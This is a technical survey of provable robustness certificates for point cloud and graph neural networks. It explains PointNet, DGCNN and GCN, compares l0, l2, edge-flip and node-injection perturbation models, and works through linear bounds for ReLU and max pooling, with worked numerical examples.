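# Provable robustness certificates for point cloud and graph neural networks under l0 and l2 perturbations

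## Networks for points and graphs, and what a certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same prediction for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Much of the work on certificates concerns image classifiers, whose input is a fixed grid of numbers. The elements of a point cloud or graph, however, have no natural order, and an attacker can add or delete elements as well as alter them. Networks for such data are therefore built differently, and a proof about them has to account for their design.

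### Point clouds, PointNet and DGCNN

A point cloud is a set of points $\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ in three-dimensional space, usually lying on the surface of an object. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce such data directly. A computer has to store the points in some order, as the rows of an $n \times 3$ matrix, but the order carries no information, because shuffling the rows leaves the set of points unchanged. A classifier should therefore give all $n!$ orderings the same label. A function whose output does not depend on the order of its input elements is called permutation-invariant.

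Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, weighed several ways of getting there. Sorting the points first does not work well, because in general no ordering of points in space is stable under small movements. Training a recurrent network on shuffled sequences scales badly to thousands of points. They settled on one small network applied to every point, followed by a maximum over the points:

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) = \gamma\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\Big).$$

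Here $h$ is the small network, which turns the three coordinates of a point into $K$ numbers, its features. The maximum runs over the points separately for each feature, and a second network $\gamma$ turns the $K$ maxima into one score per class. Suppose that $K = 2$ and that three points have the features $(1,5)$, $(4,2)$ and $(3,3)$. The maximum is $(4,5)$ in whatever order the points arrive, so the class scores cannot depend on the order either. (The third point leaves no trace in the result, a fact that proofs about PointNet can exploit.)

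The full PointNet also multiplies the coordinates and some intermediate features by matrices that auxiliary networks predict from the whole cloud. These auxiliary networks have the same pointwise-then-maximum form, so the full network is still invariant to the order of the points. This form does not restrict the network much, because, as Qi and colleagues proved, a network with enough features can approximate any continuous function of a point set to any desired accuracy.

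PointNet processes each point in isolation until the maximum. DGCNN, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, introduced, links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and computes new features from the linked pairs:

$$x_i' = \max_{j \,\in\, \text{neighbours of } i} h(x_i,\; x_j - x_i).$$

DGCNN rebuilds the neighbour graph at every layer, and in the later layers it finds neighbours by distance between features instead of distance in space. PointNet is the special case in which the edge function $h$ does not depend on the neighbour. The difference matters for certification because moving one point in DGCNN can change the neighbour lists of other points, and those lists change discontinuously.

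Reordering the input points of a DGCNN layer reorders its output feature vectors in the same way, without changing their values. This property, called permutation equivariance, holds because the distances between points do not depend on their numbering and the maximum over neighbours does not depend on their order. Taking a single maximum over all points after a stack of equivariant layers makes the whole classifier invariant to the order of the points.

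### Graphs and graph convolution

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A graph neural network receives the graph as two matrices. The attribute matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per attribute. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper, its row in $X$ records which words occur in it, and each edge is a citation. The usual task is node classification, which in this example means predicting the subjects of the remaining papers from the known subjects of a few.

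The graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, does this with layers of the form

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

$H$ holds the current features of the nodes (in the first layer, $H = X$), $W$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees $d_i$, so the entry of $\hat{A}$ for two linked nodes is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. For each node, the layer computes a weighted sum of the node's own features and those of its neighbours, then applies the same transformation to every node's sum.

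Take three nodes in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. Counting the links to themselves, their degrees are 2, 3 and 2, which gives

$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 0 \\ 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/3 & 1/\sqrt{6} \\ 0 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let each node have a single attribute, equal to 1 at node 1 and 0 elsewhere, and let $W = 1$. After one layer, the values at nodes 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.50, 0.41 and 0. Node 3 is still at 0 because it is two steps from node 1. After a second layer, its value is about 0.17. A two-layer GCN's prediction at a node thus depends on everything within two steps, so an attacker can change the prediction without modifying the node itself.

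Adding the edge 1–3 raises all degrees to 3 and makes every entry of $\hat{A}$ equal to $1/3$, so a single layer returns 0.33 at all three nodes. Node 2 did not gain or lose an edge, but its value fell from 0.41 to 0.33 because the degree of its neighbour changed. Edges are harder to handle than attributes in a proof because flipping one entry of $A$ also changes the weights on other edges.

A GCN layer is permutation-equivariant, and the check takes one line. Let $P$ be the matrix that renumbers the nodes. Renumbering turns $H$ into $PH$ and $A$ into $PAP^\top$, and since each node keeps its degree, $\hat{A}$ becomes $P\hat{A}P^\top$. The layer then returns

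$$\sigma(P\hat{A}P^\top P H W) = \sigma(P\hat{A}HW) = P\,\sigma(\hat{A}HW),$$

because $P^\top P = I$ and $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. For node classification this is the right property, as each node should keep its label when its number changes. A network that classifies whole graphs adds a sum or maximum over the nodes, which makes it invariant.

### Why surviving known attacks was not enough

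Before certificates, researchers judged a defence by attacking it. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) showed that attacks could fool PointNet, until then known for tolerating missing and noisy points. Several defences followed. One of them, DUP-Net, deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, uses a second network to refill the cloud, and passes the result to PointNet. In its designers' test, it was 84.5% accurate on attacked clouds, against 86.3% on unaltered ones, but the attack was designed to fool PointNet without the defence.

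Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, attacked the whole pipeline instead, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. Their alterations were about twice as large on average, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But size does not explain the collapse, because a separate attack that moved no coordinate by more than 0.01, in clouds scaled from −1 to 1, left DUP-Net with 5.4% accuracy.

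Research on graphs followed the same pattern a few years later. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an attack that flips one edge or attribute at a time, choosing the change that does the most damage in a simplified GCN. Designers of defences often tested them on graphs that Nettack had already altered, without adapting the attack to the defence. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) categorised 49 published defences and built a separate attack for each of seven of them. Measured robustness dropped by 40% on average. When the attack targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another.

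These results concern the defences of their time, but the attacks are still studied. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, still describes the search for harmful graph changes as "strikingly effective", and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) again includes Nettack among the attacks it measures. The underlying problem is logical, since a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter observed about image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

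### Certificates

A certificate replaces the search for a harmful change by a proof that none exists. It always refers to a perturbation model, the set $B(x)$ of changed inputs that it covers. A budget usually fixes the size of this set, for instance a limit on how many points or edges may change (an l0 budget) or on the Euclidean length of the whole change (an l2 budget). Let $s_y(x')$ be the score of class $y$ on the input $x'$, and let $y^*$ be the class that the network predicts for $x$. The worst-case margin is

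$$m(x) = \min_{x' \in B(x)} \; \min_{y \neq y^*} \big[s_{y^*}(x') - s_y(x')\big].$$

If $m(x) > 0$, the predicted class stays ahead of all others on every allowed input, so the prediction cannot change. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, set up the first certificate for GCNs this way, where $x$ is the attributes of a node and its surroundings. Computing the minimum exactly usually takes too much computation, but a lower bound is enough, since if the bound is positive, the margin is too.

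For example, suppose a linear classifier predicts class 1 when the score $3u + 4v$ is positive and class 2 otherwise. The input $(u,v) = (2,1)$ has a score of 10. A change $\delta$ to the input alters the score by at most $5\|\delta\|_2$, because the vector $(3,4)$ has length 5. No change shorter than 2 can therefore flip the prediction, but a change slightly longer than 2, directly toward the boundary, does. The looser bound $(3+4)\|\delta\|_2$ is also correct, but it certifies only changes shorter than $10/7$, or about 1.43, so it misses those with lengths between 1.43 and 2.

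Both bounds in the example are sound, but only the first is complete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the definitions from logic, where a proof method is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. A sound certification procedure therefore never certifies a prediction that some allowed change can alter, and a complete one certifies every prediction that no allowed change can alter. When a sound but incomplete procedure returns no certificate, an allowed change may be able to alter the prediction, or the bound may be too loose to show that none can.

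Soundness is indispensable, while completeness is a luxury. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, point out that complete verification is NP-complete, so that no known method avoids running times that can explode as networks grow. They also separate deterministic procedures from probabilistic ones. A probabilistic procedure estimates some quantity by random sampling, and has a small chance, fixed in advance at 0.1% for example, of certifying a prediction that it should not. (The vocabulary of errors varies. Li and colleagues count a robust prediction without a certificate as a false negative, whereas Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, call the same event a false positive.)

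Tightness is a weaker property than completeness, and it depends on what information a certificate uses. Cohen and colleagues start from an ordinary network, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Their certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise. They proved that for any change beyond the certified distance, some base classifier with those same probabilities would lead to a different smoothed prediction. A certificate is tight in this sense if enlarging it would require more information about the classifier. The network in use may well be less fragile than that worst case, so a tight certificate can still fail to certify predictions that are robust.

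### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest budget for which a procedure certifies it. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate proves only that the prediction does not change within the budget. Experiments therefore measure certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the network classifies correctly and whose certificates cover a given budget.

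Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy that survives any allowed attack. Each case it counts is correct on the original input and constant over the whole perturbation set, so no allowed attack can spoil it. Accuracy under a known attack errs in the other direction. It still counts the cases that this attack failed to break but a better one would. For the same classifier and the same perturbation model,

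$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the worst allowed attack} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under a known attack}.$$

Suppose that a network classifies 80 of 100 clouds correctly, that a procedure certifies 55 of these as robust, and that an attack breaks 15 of the other 25. The number of correctly classified clouds that are robust is then between 55 and 65, because ten are neither certified nor broken. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower bound. If the certification procedure is probabilistic, there is a small chance that the lower bound is wrong.

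The direction of each bound also determines which comparisons between classifiers are safe. In *PointGuard*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2021) let an attacker alter 30 points in each test cloud of the ModelNet40 dataset. Plain PointNet scored 0% under a known attack. The PointGuard classifier, which takes a majority vote over random subsets of 16 points, had a certified accuracy of 69.7%. Because 0% is an upper bound on PointNet's accuracy under attack and 69.7% is a lower bound on PointGuard's, no attack within that budget can reverse their order. If PointNet had scored 75% under the known attack, these bounds would not have shown which classifier was more robust.

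### Datasets

Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- ModelNet40 holds 12,311 computer-made models of objects in 40 categories; point clouds sampled from them are clean and complete.
- ScanObjectNN holds scans of real objects in 15 categories, with background clutter and missing parts.
- Cora-ML is a citation network of machine-learning papers, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges in its largest connected part. The similarly named Cora, with 2,708 nodes, is a different graph.
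- Citeseer is a citation network of 3,327 papers in six classes, with 4,732 edges; some experiments keep only its largest connected part, of 2,110 nodes.
- PubMed is a larger citation network, with 19,717 papers in three classes and 44,338 edges.

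## Which changes to a point cloud or graph are covered

Researchers measure changes to point clouds and graphs in several ways, so two certificates with the same numerical budget can cover very different sets of inputs. The common perturbation models all describe evasion, in which an attacker changes the input of a trained network. Changes to the training data require separate proofs.

### Moving points

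Write a cloud of $n$ points as an $n \times 3$ matrix $X$ whose row $x_i$ holds the coordinates of point $i$. The total l2 model limits the Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$B_{\text{total}}(X,\varepsilon) = \{X' : \|X'-X\|_F \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \|X'-X\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i'-x_i\|_2^2}.$$

The $\ell_2$ distance between a point cloud $X$ and its perturbed version $X'$ is the Frobenius norm of $X'-X$. If one point moves by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest stay put, the distance is $\sqrt{0.09+0.16} = 0.5$. A bound on this distance lets the attacker move one point by the full amount or move all the points by less. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, start from this distance when they certify PointNet and DGCNN, then extend it to ignore the order of the points.

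The per-point model limits the displacement of each point separately:

$$B_{\text{point}}(X,\varepsilon) = \{X' : \|x_i'-x_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The same two moves now need a budget of only 0.4, but that budget also lets the attacker move every other point by 0.4.

For the same $\varepsilon$, the per-point set is the larger one. No single point can move further than the total displacement, and $n$ displacements of at most $\varepsilon$ add up to a total of at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. Hence

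$$B_{\text{total}}(X,\varepsilon) \subseteq B_{\text{point}}(X,\varepsilon) \subseteq B_{\text{total}}(X,\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon).$$

For 1,024 points, $\sqrt{n}$ is 32. The following changes to such a cloud all have the same total displacement:

| Change | Total l2 budget needed | Per-point l2 budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| One point moves by 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 16 points move by 0.08 each | 0.32 | 0.08 |
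| All 1,024 points move by 0.01 each | 0.32 | 0.01 |

A certificate for a total displacement of 0.32 therefore guarantees a per-point budget of only 0.01. A certificate for a per-point budget of 0.32 covers every change with a total displacement up to 0.32, and some with totals as large as 10.24.

Papers use both models, sometimes within the same paper. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, announce certificates against global l2 perturbations, but their formal definition limits each point separately. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, a tool that computes bounds through PointNet layer by layer, also define a separate budget for each point. Their formula for the worst case, however, fits a total budget. Suppose a score is linear in the coordinates, and let $a_i$ be the vector of coefficients for point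 $i$. The largest drop in the score is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|a_i\|_2^2} \;\text{ under a total budget,} \qquad \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i \|a_i\|_2 \;\text{ under a per-point budget.}$$

If two points have coefficient vectors of lengths 5 and 12, the drops are $13\varepsilon$ and $17\varepsilon$. Mu and colleagues take a single norm over all coefficients, which gives $13\varepsilon$.

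Their results also suggest that the l2 radii are total budgets rather than per-point budgets, and it is safest to read them that way. For a five-layer PointNet with max pooling on 1,024 points, the average certified radius is 0.0135 when the budget limits each coordinate separately (an l∞ budget) and 0.0393 for l2, a ratio of 2.9. If the l2 budget applied to each point, the exact l2 radius could be at most 1.73 times the exact coordinate radius, because a cube with half-side $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$ fits inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

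The difference between per-point and total budgets matters when comparing methods. Schuchardt and colleagues compare their own total radii of up to 0.8 with the average radius of 0.959 that 3DVerifier reached for a full PointNet on 1,024 points. This comparison is fair whether 0.959 is a per-point or a total budget, because a per-point certificate also covers a total budget of the same size. But reading 0.959 as a per-point budget would mean that every point could move by that much, which is nearly enough to collapse a cloud scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1 onto its centre.

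Some layer-by-layer tools limit other quantities. Lorenz and colleagues' verifier, *3DCertify*, takes as input a range for a parameter such as a rotation angle. A 60° rotation moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 1 unit, far beyond the usual l2 budgets, but the attacker cannot move each point independently.

### Replacing, adding and deleting points

An attacker who controls a few points may be able to put them anywhere. The natural budget is then the number of changed points, whatever the size of each change. Liu and colleagues measure the difference between a cloud $T$ and its altered version $T^*$ by

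$$d(T,T^*) = \max(|T|,|T^*|) - |T \cap T^*|,$$

where the bars count points and $T \cap T^*$ contains the points that both clouds share. The perturbation set for a budget $r$ consists of all clouds with $d(T,T^*) \le r$.

If $T = \{a,b,c,d,e\}$ and $T^* = \{a,b,c,f\}$, the clouds share three points, so their difference is $\max(5,4)-3=2$. The attacker replaced $d$ with $f$ and deleted $e$. Adding two points to $T$ also gives a difference of 2, since $\max(5,7)-5=2$.

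The distance $d$ is the larger of the number of points that disappeared, $|T|-|T\cap T^*|$, and the number of new points, $|T^*|-|T\cap T^*|$. A replacement therefore counts as 1 even though it is a deletion plus an addition, which matters for some proofs. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides a cloud into parts with a hash function that assigns each point to a part according to its coordinates. An added or deleted point affects one part, but a replaced point can affect two, so *PointCert* counts replacements double when computing the certified number of points.

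An l2 ball cannot include changes in the number of points. If an attacker deletes one of 1,024 points, $X$ has 1,024 rows and $X'$ has 1,023, so the difference $X'-X$ is undefined. Replacing the missing row with zeros would define it, but its size would depend arbitrarily on where the deleted point was, for example 0.1 for a point near the origin and 1 for a point further out. (PointNet partly avoids this problem because its maximum ignores duplicates, so deleting a point has the same effect as moving it onto another point of the cloud.) For the same reason, as Liu and colleagues note, smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness only against attacks that keep the number of points fixed.

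Even with a fixed number of points, neither the l0 nor the l2 model contains the other. Moving all 1,024 points by a millionth is a tiny l2 change, but it requires an l0 budget of 1,024. If $t$ points each move by at most $s$, their total l2 displacement is at most $\sqrt{t}\,s$, so an l2 radius of $\varepsilon$ covers $\lfloor \varepsilon^2/s^2 \rfloor$ such points. In a sphere of radius 1, a point can move by up to 2, so an l2 radius of 0.8 does not cover even one freely moved point. Covering 50 would take an l2 radius of about 14.1.

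### Flipping attributes and edges

Many graph datasets have binary attributes, such as whether a word occurs in a paper. A flip changes an entry by exactly 1, so an l2 ball with a radius below 1 contains only the original graph. Zügner and Günnemann therefore count flips. Their attacker has a global budget $Q$ for the target node and its surroundings and a local budget $q$ for each node:

$$\{X' \in \{0,1\}^{N \times D} : \|X'-X\|_0 \le Q,\;\; \|X'_i - X_i\|_0 \le q \text{ for every node } i\}.$$

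Here $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries and $X_i$ is the row of node $i$. If a graph has three nodes with four attributes each and $Q=2$, the attacker can produce 79 attribute matrices, including the original. A local budget of $q=1$ rules out two flips at the same node, which leaves 61.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, define the corresponding model for edges. They divide the possible edges into fixed ones, which the attacker cannot touch, and fragile ones, which the attacker may include or leave out. If $E$ and $E'$ are the edge sets before and after the attack, and $E_v$ and $E'_v$ contain the edges that start at node $v$, the budgets are

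$$|E' \setminus E| + |E \setminus E'| \le B, \qquad |E'_v \setminus E_v| + |E_v \setminus E'_v| \le b_v \text{ for every node } v.$$

Twenty fragile edges allow $2^{20}$, or more than a million, different graphs. A global budget of $B=2$ reduces this to 211. Local budgets alone restrict an attacker much less in a large graph. With $b_v = 1$ at every node of Cora-ML, up to 2,810 edges can change at once. However, for networks whose predictions are linear in PageRank scores, which record how often a random walk visits each node, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute the exact worst case under local budgets in polynomial time. Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard.

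Edge budgets also depend on what counts as one change. Bojchevski and Günnemann count directed edges. In an undirected graph, flipping one edge changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, so a limit of six changed entries allows three flips.

### Separate budgets for insertions and deletions

Real graphs contain few of their possible edges. In Cora-ML, an attacker has almost 500 possible insertions for every possible deletion. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, accordingly give the attacker one budget $r_a$ for additions and another, $r_d$, for deletions. If the binary vector $x$ lists all entries that can change, the model is

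$$B_{r_a,r_d}(x) = \{x' : \text{at most } r_a \text{ entries go from 0 to 1, and at most } r_d \text{ from 1 to 0}\}.$$

For $x = (1,1,0,0,0)$, $r_a = 1$ and $r_d = 2$, there are four ways to add entries (none, or any one of three) and four ways to delete them, which gives 16 vectors. Both budgets are global, and $x$ can contain edges, attributes or both.

An ordinary l0 budget of $r$ lets the attacker choose how to divide the changes between additions and deletions, so an l0 certificate requires certifying every pair with $r_a + r_d = r$. For $r=3$, the pairs are $(0,3)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,0)$, and the l0 certificate fails if any of them can't be certified.

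Schuchardt and colleagues instead assign a weight $c^+$ to each insertion and $c^-$ to each deletion, and limit the attacker's total weight to a single budget. With $c^+=4$, $c^-=1$ and a budget of 8, the attacker can make two insertions, one insertion and four deletions, or eight deletions. Earlier deterministic certificates allowed only weights of 1 and infinity, where an infinite weight forbids that type of change.

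In experiments with attribute flips on Citeseer, counting each insertion as 4 units of the perturbation budget instead of 1 raised the certified accuracy of a two-layer GCN from 6.6% to 23.4% at a budget of 25. Some increase is unsurprising, because a higher weight shrinks the set of allowed perturbations. But giving deletions a higher weight had no noticeable effect, which suggests that insertions account for most of the loss in certified accuracy there. For edge changes on PROTEINS, a graph classification dataset, certified accuracy was instead higher when deletions had the higher weight (61.2%) than when insertions did (55.6%).

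### Injecting nodes

On a social network, creating a new account is often easier than altering someone else's. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, let the attacker add up to $\rho$ nodes with arbitrary features and at most $\tau$ edges each:

$$B_{\rho,\tau}(G) = \{G' : G' \text{ adds at most } \rho \text{ nodes to } G, \text{ each of degree at most } \tau\}.$$

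The original nodes' features and the edges among those nodes do not change. With $\rho=2$ and $\tau=3$, the attacker can add at most six edges.

Certificates for edge flips do not directly apply to node injection, because adding $\rho$ nodes enlarges the adjacency matrix from $n \times n$ to $(n+\rho)\times(n+\rho)$. As with added points, the difference between the original and perturbed matrices is then undefined. Some proofs also assume that the attacker cannot extend the set of nodes that influence a prediction. One injected node with two edges can break this assumption by connecting two distant nodes, which are then two steps apart and can affect each other in a two-layer GCN.

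### Controlling a few nodes

An attacker may control a handful of accounts without being free to change them beyond recognition. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, combine a limit $r$ on the number of changed rows with a limit on the size of the whole change. For real-valued features and l2 distance, the model is

$$B^r_{2,\varepsilon}(X) = \{X' : \text{at most } r \text{ rows differ from } X, \text{ and } \|X'-X\|_F \le \varepsilon\}.$$

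Let $r=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The attacker may move the features of one node by 0.6 and those of another by 0.8, for a total l2 change of 1. The attacker may not move three nodes by 0.1 each, even though the total is only about 0.17, or move one node by 1.2. If $r$ equals the number of nodes, only the l2 limit applies, and if $\varepsilon$ is infinite, only the limit on the number of nodes applies. The edges of the graph do not change in this model.

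### Which certificates cover which changes

No single mechanism covers all of these models. In the table, a fixed number of points or nodes means the attacker cannot add or delete any.

| Mechanism of the certificate | Changes covered | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer bounds for PointNet | l1, l2 or l∞ displacement; rotations and similar transformations | Fixed number of points |
| Gaussian noise on coordinates | Total l2 displacement | Fixed number of points |
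| Voting over parts of a cloud grouped by frequency | l2 displacement, with a per-point definition | Fixed number of points |
| Voting over random or hashed subsets of points | Points modified, added or deleted, in any combination | Limits the number of changed points, not the distance they move |
| Bounds on, or exact optimisation of, the worst change in particular graph networks | Attribute flips or edge flips, with local and global budgets | Fixed number of nodes; each proof fits particular architectures |
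| Random flips of attributes and edges | Attribute and edge flips, with separate budgets for additions and deletions | Fixed number of nodes; global budgets only |
| Random deletion of nodes and edges | Injected nodes with arbitrary features | Limited number of edges per injected node; original edges unchanged |
| Noise on a random subset of nodes | Features of a few nodes, with a bounded total change | Fixed number of nodes; edges unchanged |

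## Bounding PointNet layer by layer

The maximum over points gives PointNet a simple certificate of its own. Let $u_k(S)$ be the largest value of feature $k$ over the points of a cloud $S$. For each of the $K$ features, choose one point that attains this maximum. Qi and colleagues call the chosen points critical. There are at most $K$ of them, and often fewer, because one point can attain several maxima at once. Let $C_S$ be the set of critical points. The upper-bound shape $N_S$ contains every position in space where no feature exceeds its maximum:

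$$N_S = \{p : h_k(p) \le u_k(S) \text{ for every } k\}.$$

Every cloud $T$ with $C_S \subseteq T \subseteq N_S$ has the same class scores as $S$, because the rest of the network receives only the maxima, and these are the same for both clouds. The maxima of $T$ cannot be lower than those of $S$ because $T$ contains the critical points, and they cannot be higher because $T$ lies inside $N_S$.

In the earlier example with features $(1,5)$, $(4,2)$ and $(3,3)$, the first two points are critical. An attacker can delete the third point, move it anywhere inside $N_S$, or add a thousand points with features such as $(4,5)$ or $(0,1)$, without changing the output.

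The guarantee allows any number of changes but restricts which points may change, whereas an attacker with an l0 budget can choose any points. Deleting one critical point usually lowers a maximum, and the theorem does not cover this case, so by itself it does not certify even an l0 budget of 1. It gives no l2 radius either, because the slightest movement of a critical point can change a maximum. The limit of $K$ critical points is also weak in practice, since the standard PointNet pools 1,024 features and usually receives 1,024 points, so every point could be critical. When Qi and colleagues deleted half of the points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points, but an attacker would choose which points to delete.

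The proof also assumes that $h$ is fixed. In the full PointNet, two alignment networks compute matrices from the whole cloud, so deleting a point that is not critical for the final maximum can still change a matrix, and therefore the features of all other points. The guarantee then requires $T$ to also contain the critical points of both alignment networks and lie inside their upper-bound shapes. Each alignment network pools another 1,024 features, which raises the limit to 3,072 critical points.

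### Linear bounds from layer to layer

A certificate for small movements has to allow for changes to critical points as well. Verifiers for PointNet compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron that hold for all allowed clouds at once. The bounds are linear functions of the neurons in the previous layer. A linear layer needs no approximation. For a ReLU neuron whose input $y$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the usual bounds are

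$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u(y-l)}{u-l}, \qquad \alpha = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

If $y$ lies between −1 and 3, the upper bound is $0.75y + 0.75$. The verifier then replaces $y$ by its own bounds in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the input coordinates remain. This gives a linear lower bound $a^\top x + c$ on the margin between the predicted class and another class. For a total l2 budget $\varepsilon$ around the cloud $x_0$, the smallest value of this bound is

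$$a^\top x_0 + c - \varepsilon \|a\|_2.$$

If the attacker can instead move each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the sum of absolute values $\|a\|_1$ replaces $\|a\|_2$. A positive result for every other class certifies the prediction.

Substituting backward preserves relations between neurons that plain intervals lose. Suppose two neurons both equal the coordinate $x$, which lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting their intervals gives a range from −2 to 2, whereas substitution gives the exact difference, $x - x = 0$.

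The procedure is sound because each bound holds over the whole range of its inputs, but incomplete because the gaps between the bounds and the true values add up from layer to layer.

### The maximum over points

The bounds lose much of their precision at the pooling layer. Lorenz and colleagues compared the upper and lower bounds after each layer of PointNet and found that the gap between them grew much larger after max pooling. A ReLU neuron has a single input, but each pooled feature depends on all $n$ points, and different points may attain the maximum in different parts of the perturbation set. There are up to $n^K$ ways to assign a largest point to each of $K$ features, which is too many to treat separately.

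An example with two points and one feature shows what a verifier can do instead. Let the feature have a value $a$ between −1 and 0.25 at the first point, and a value $b$ between 0 and 1 at the second. The pooled feature is $y = \max(a,b)$. A good lower bound is easy to find, since $y \ge b$. For the upper bound, DeepPoly, an older verifier on which 3DCertify builds, uses the largest possible value, $y \le 1$, which no longer depends on $a$ or $b$. 3DCertify computes the convex hull of all possible combinations of $a$, $b$ and $y$, the smallest convex region that contains them, and derives from it the bound

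$$y \le 0.25 + 0.75b.$$

At $b=0$ the right-hand side is 0.25, the largest value that $a$ can take, and at $b=1$ it is 1.

The improvement matters when later layers combine several features. Suppose a second pooled feature always equals $b$, and the margin of the predicted class is $0.3 + b - y$. The constant bound gives a margin of at least $b - 0.7$, which may be as low as −0.7, so it does not certify the prediction. The sloping bound gives at least $0.05 + 0.25b$, which is always positive, so the prediction is robust.

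The computation needed for a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs. 3DCertify therefore divides the points into groups of about ten, bounds the maximum of each group, and then bounds the maximum of these maxima in the same way. In a test with 64 points, it certified the same share of clouds with group sizes of 4, 8 and 12, but the time per cloud rose from 56 to 119 seconds. Larger groups took more than three hours.

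Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced MaxLin, which avoids convex hulls altogether. Let $x_i$ be the input with the largest upper bound $u_i$, let $l_i$ be its lower bound, and let $u_j$ be the second-largest upper bound. If $l_i \ge u_j$, then $x_i$ is always the maximum. Otherwise MaxLin uses

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\le\; u_j + \frac{u_i-u_j}{u_i-l_i}\,(x_i-l_i).$$

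The right-hand side is at least $u_j$, so the bound holds whenever another input is the largest. It also holds when $x_i$ is the largest, because the line lies above $x_i$ at $l_i$ and meets it at $u_i$. In the example, the formula gives $0.25 + 0.75b$ again.

Mu and colleagues print a different upper bound for 3DVerifier, $x_i$ itself. In the example, this gives $y \le b$, which is false at $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0$. If the margin were $0.2 + b - y$, the printed formula would certify 0.2, although the true margin at these values is −0.05. The formula is therefore unsound, and if the released program also uses it, the radii that 3DVerifier reports for networks with max pooling are not certificates. Networks with average pooling are unaffected, since an average is linear and needs no approximation.

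### Rotations and other transformations

For rotations, 3DCertify bounds the coordinates by linear functions of the angle $\theta$. Consider a point at $(1,0,0)$ that turns around the vertical axis, so that its second coordinate is $\sin\theta$. By Taylor's theorem,

$$\sin\theta = \theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 \sin\xi$$

for some $\xi$ between 0 and $\theta$. The last term is the error of the linear approximation. For angles up to ±90°, the tool's interval arithmetic bounds the error only by $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23, which is more than the radius of the object. For angles up to ±1°, the error is below 0.000003. 3DCertify therefore cuts a range of rotations into pieces 2° wide and certifies each piece separately. A range of ±60° around one axis takes 60 pieces, and a range of only ±5° around three axes takes 125, because the numbers for the three axes multiply.

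Substituting the bounds back to the rotation angle, rather than to the coordinates, accounts for the points turning together. With clouds of 64 points, Lorenz and colleagues certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects for rotations of up to ±60° around the vertical axis, and 58.7% for rotations of up to ±5° around all three axes. With plain intervals for the coordinates, they certified 54.3% and 0%. The same approach covers twisting, tapering and shearing, and the linear bounds are exact for shearing.

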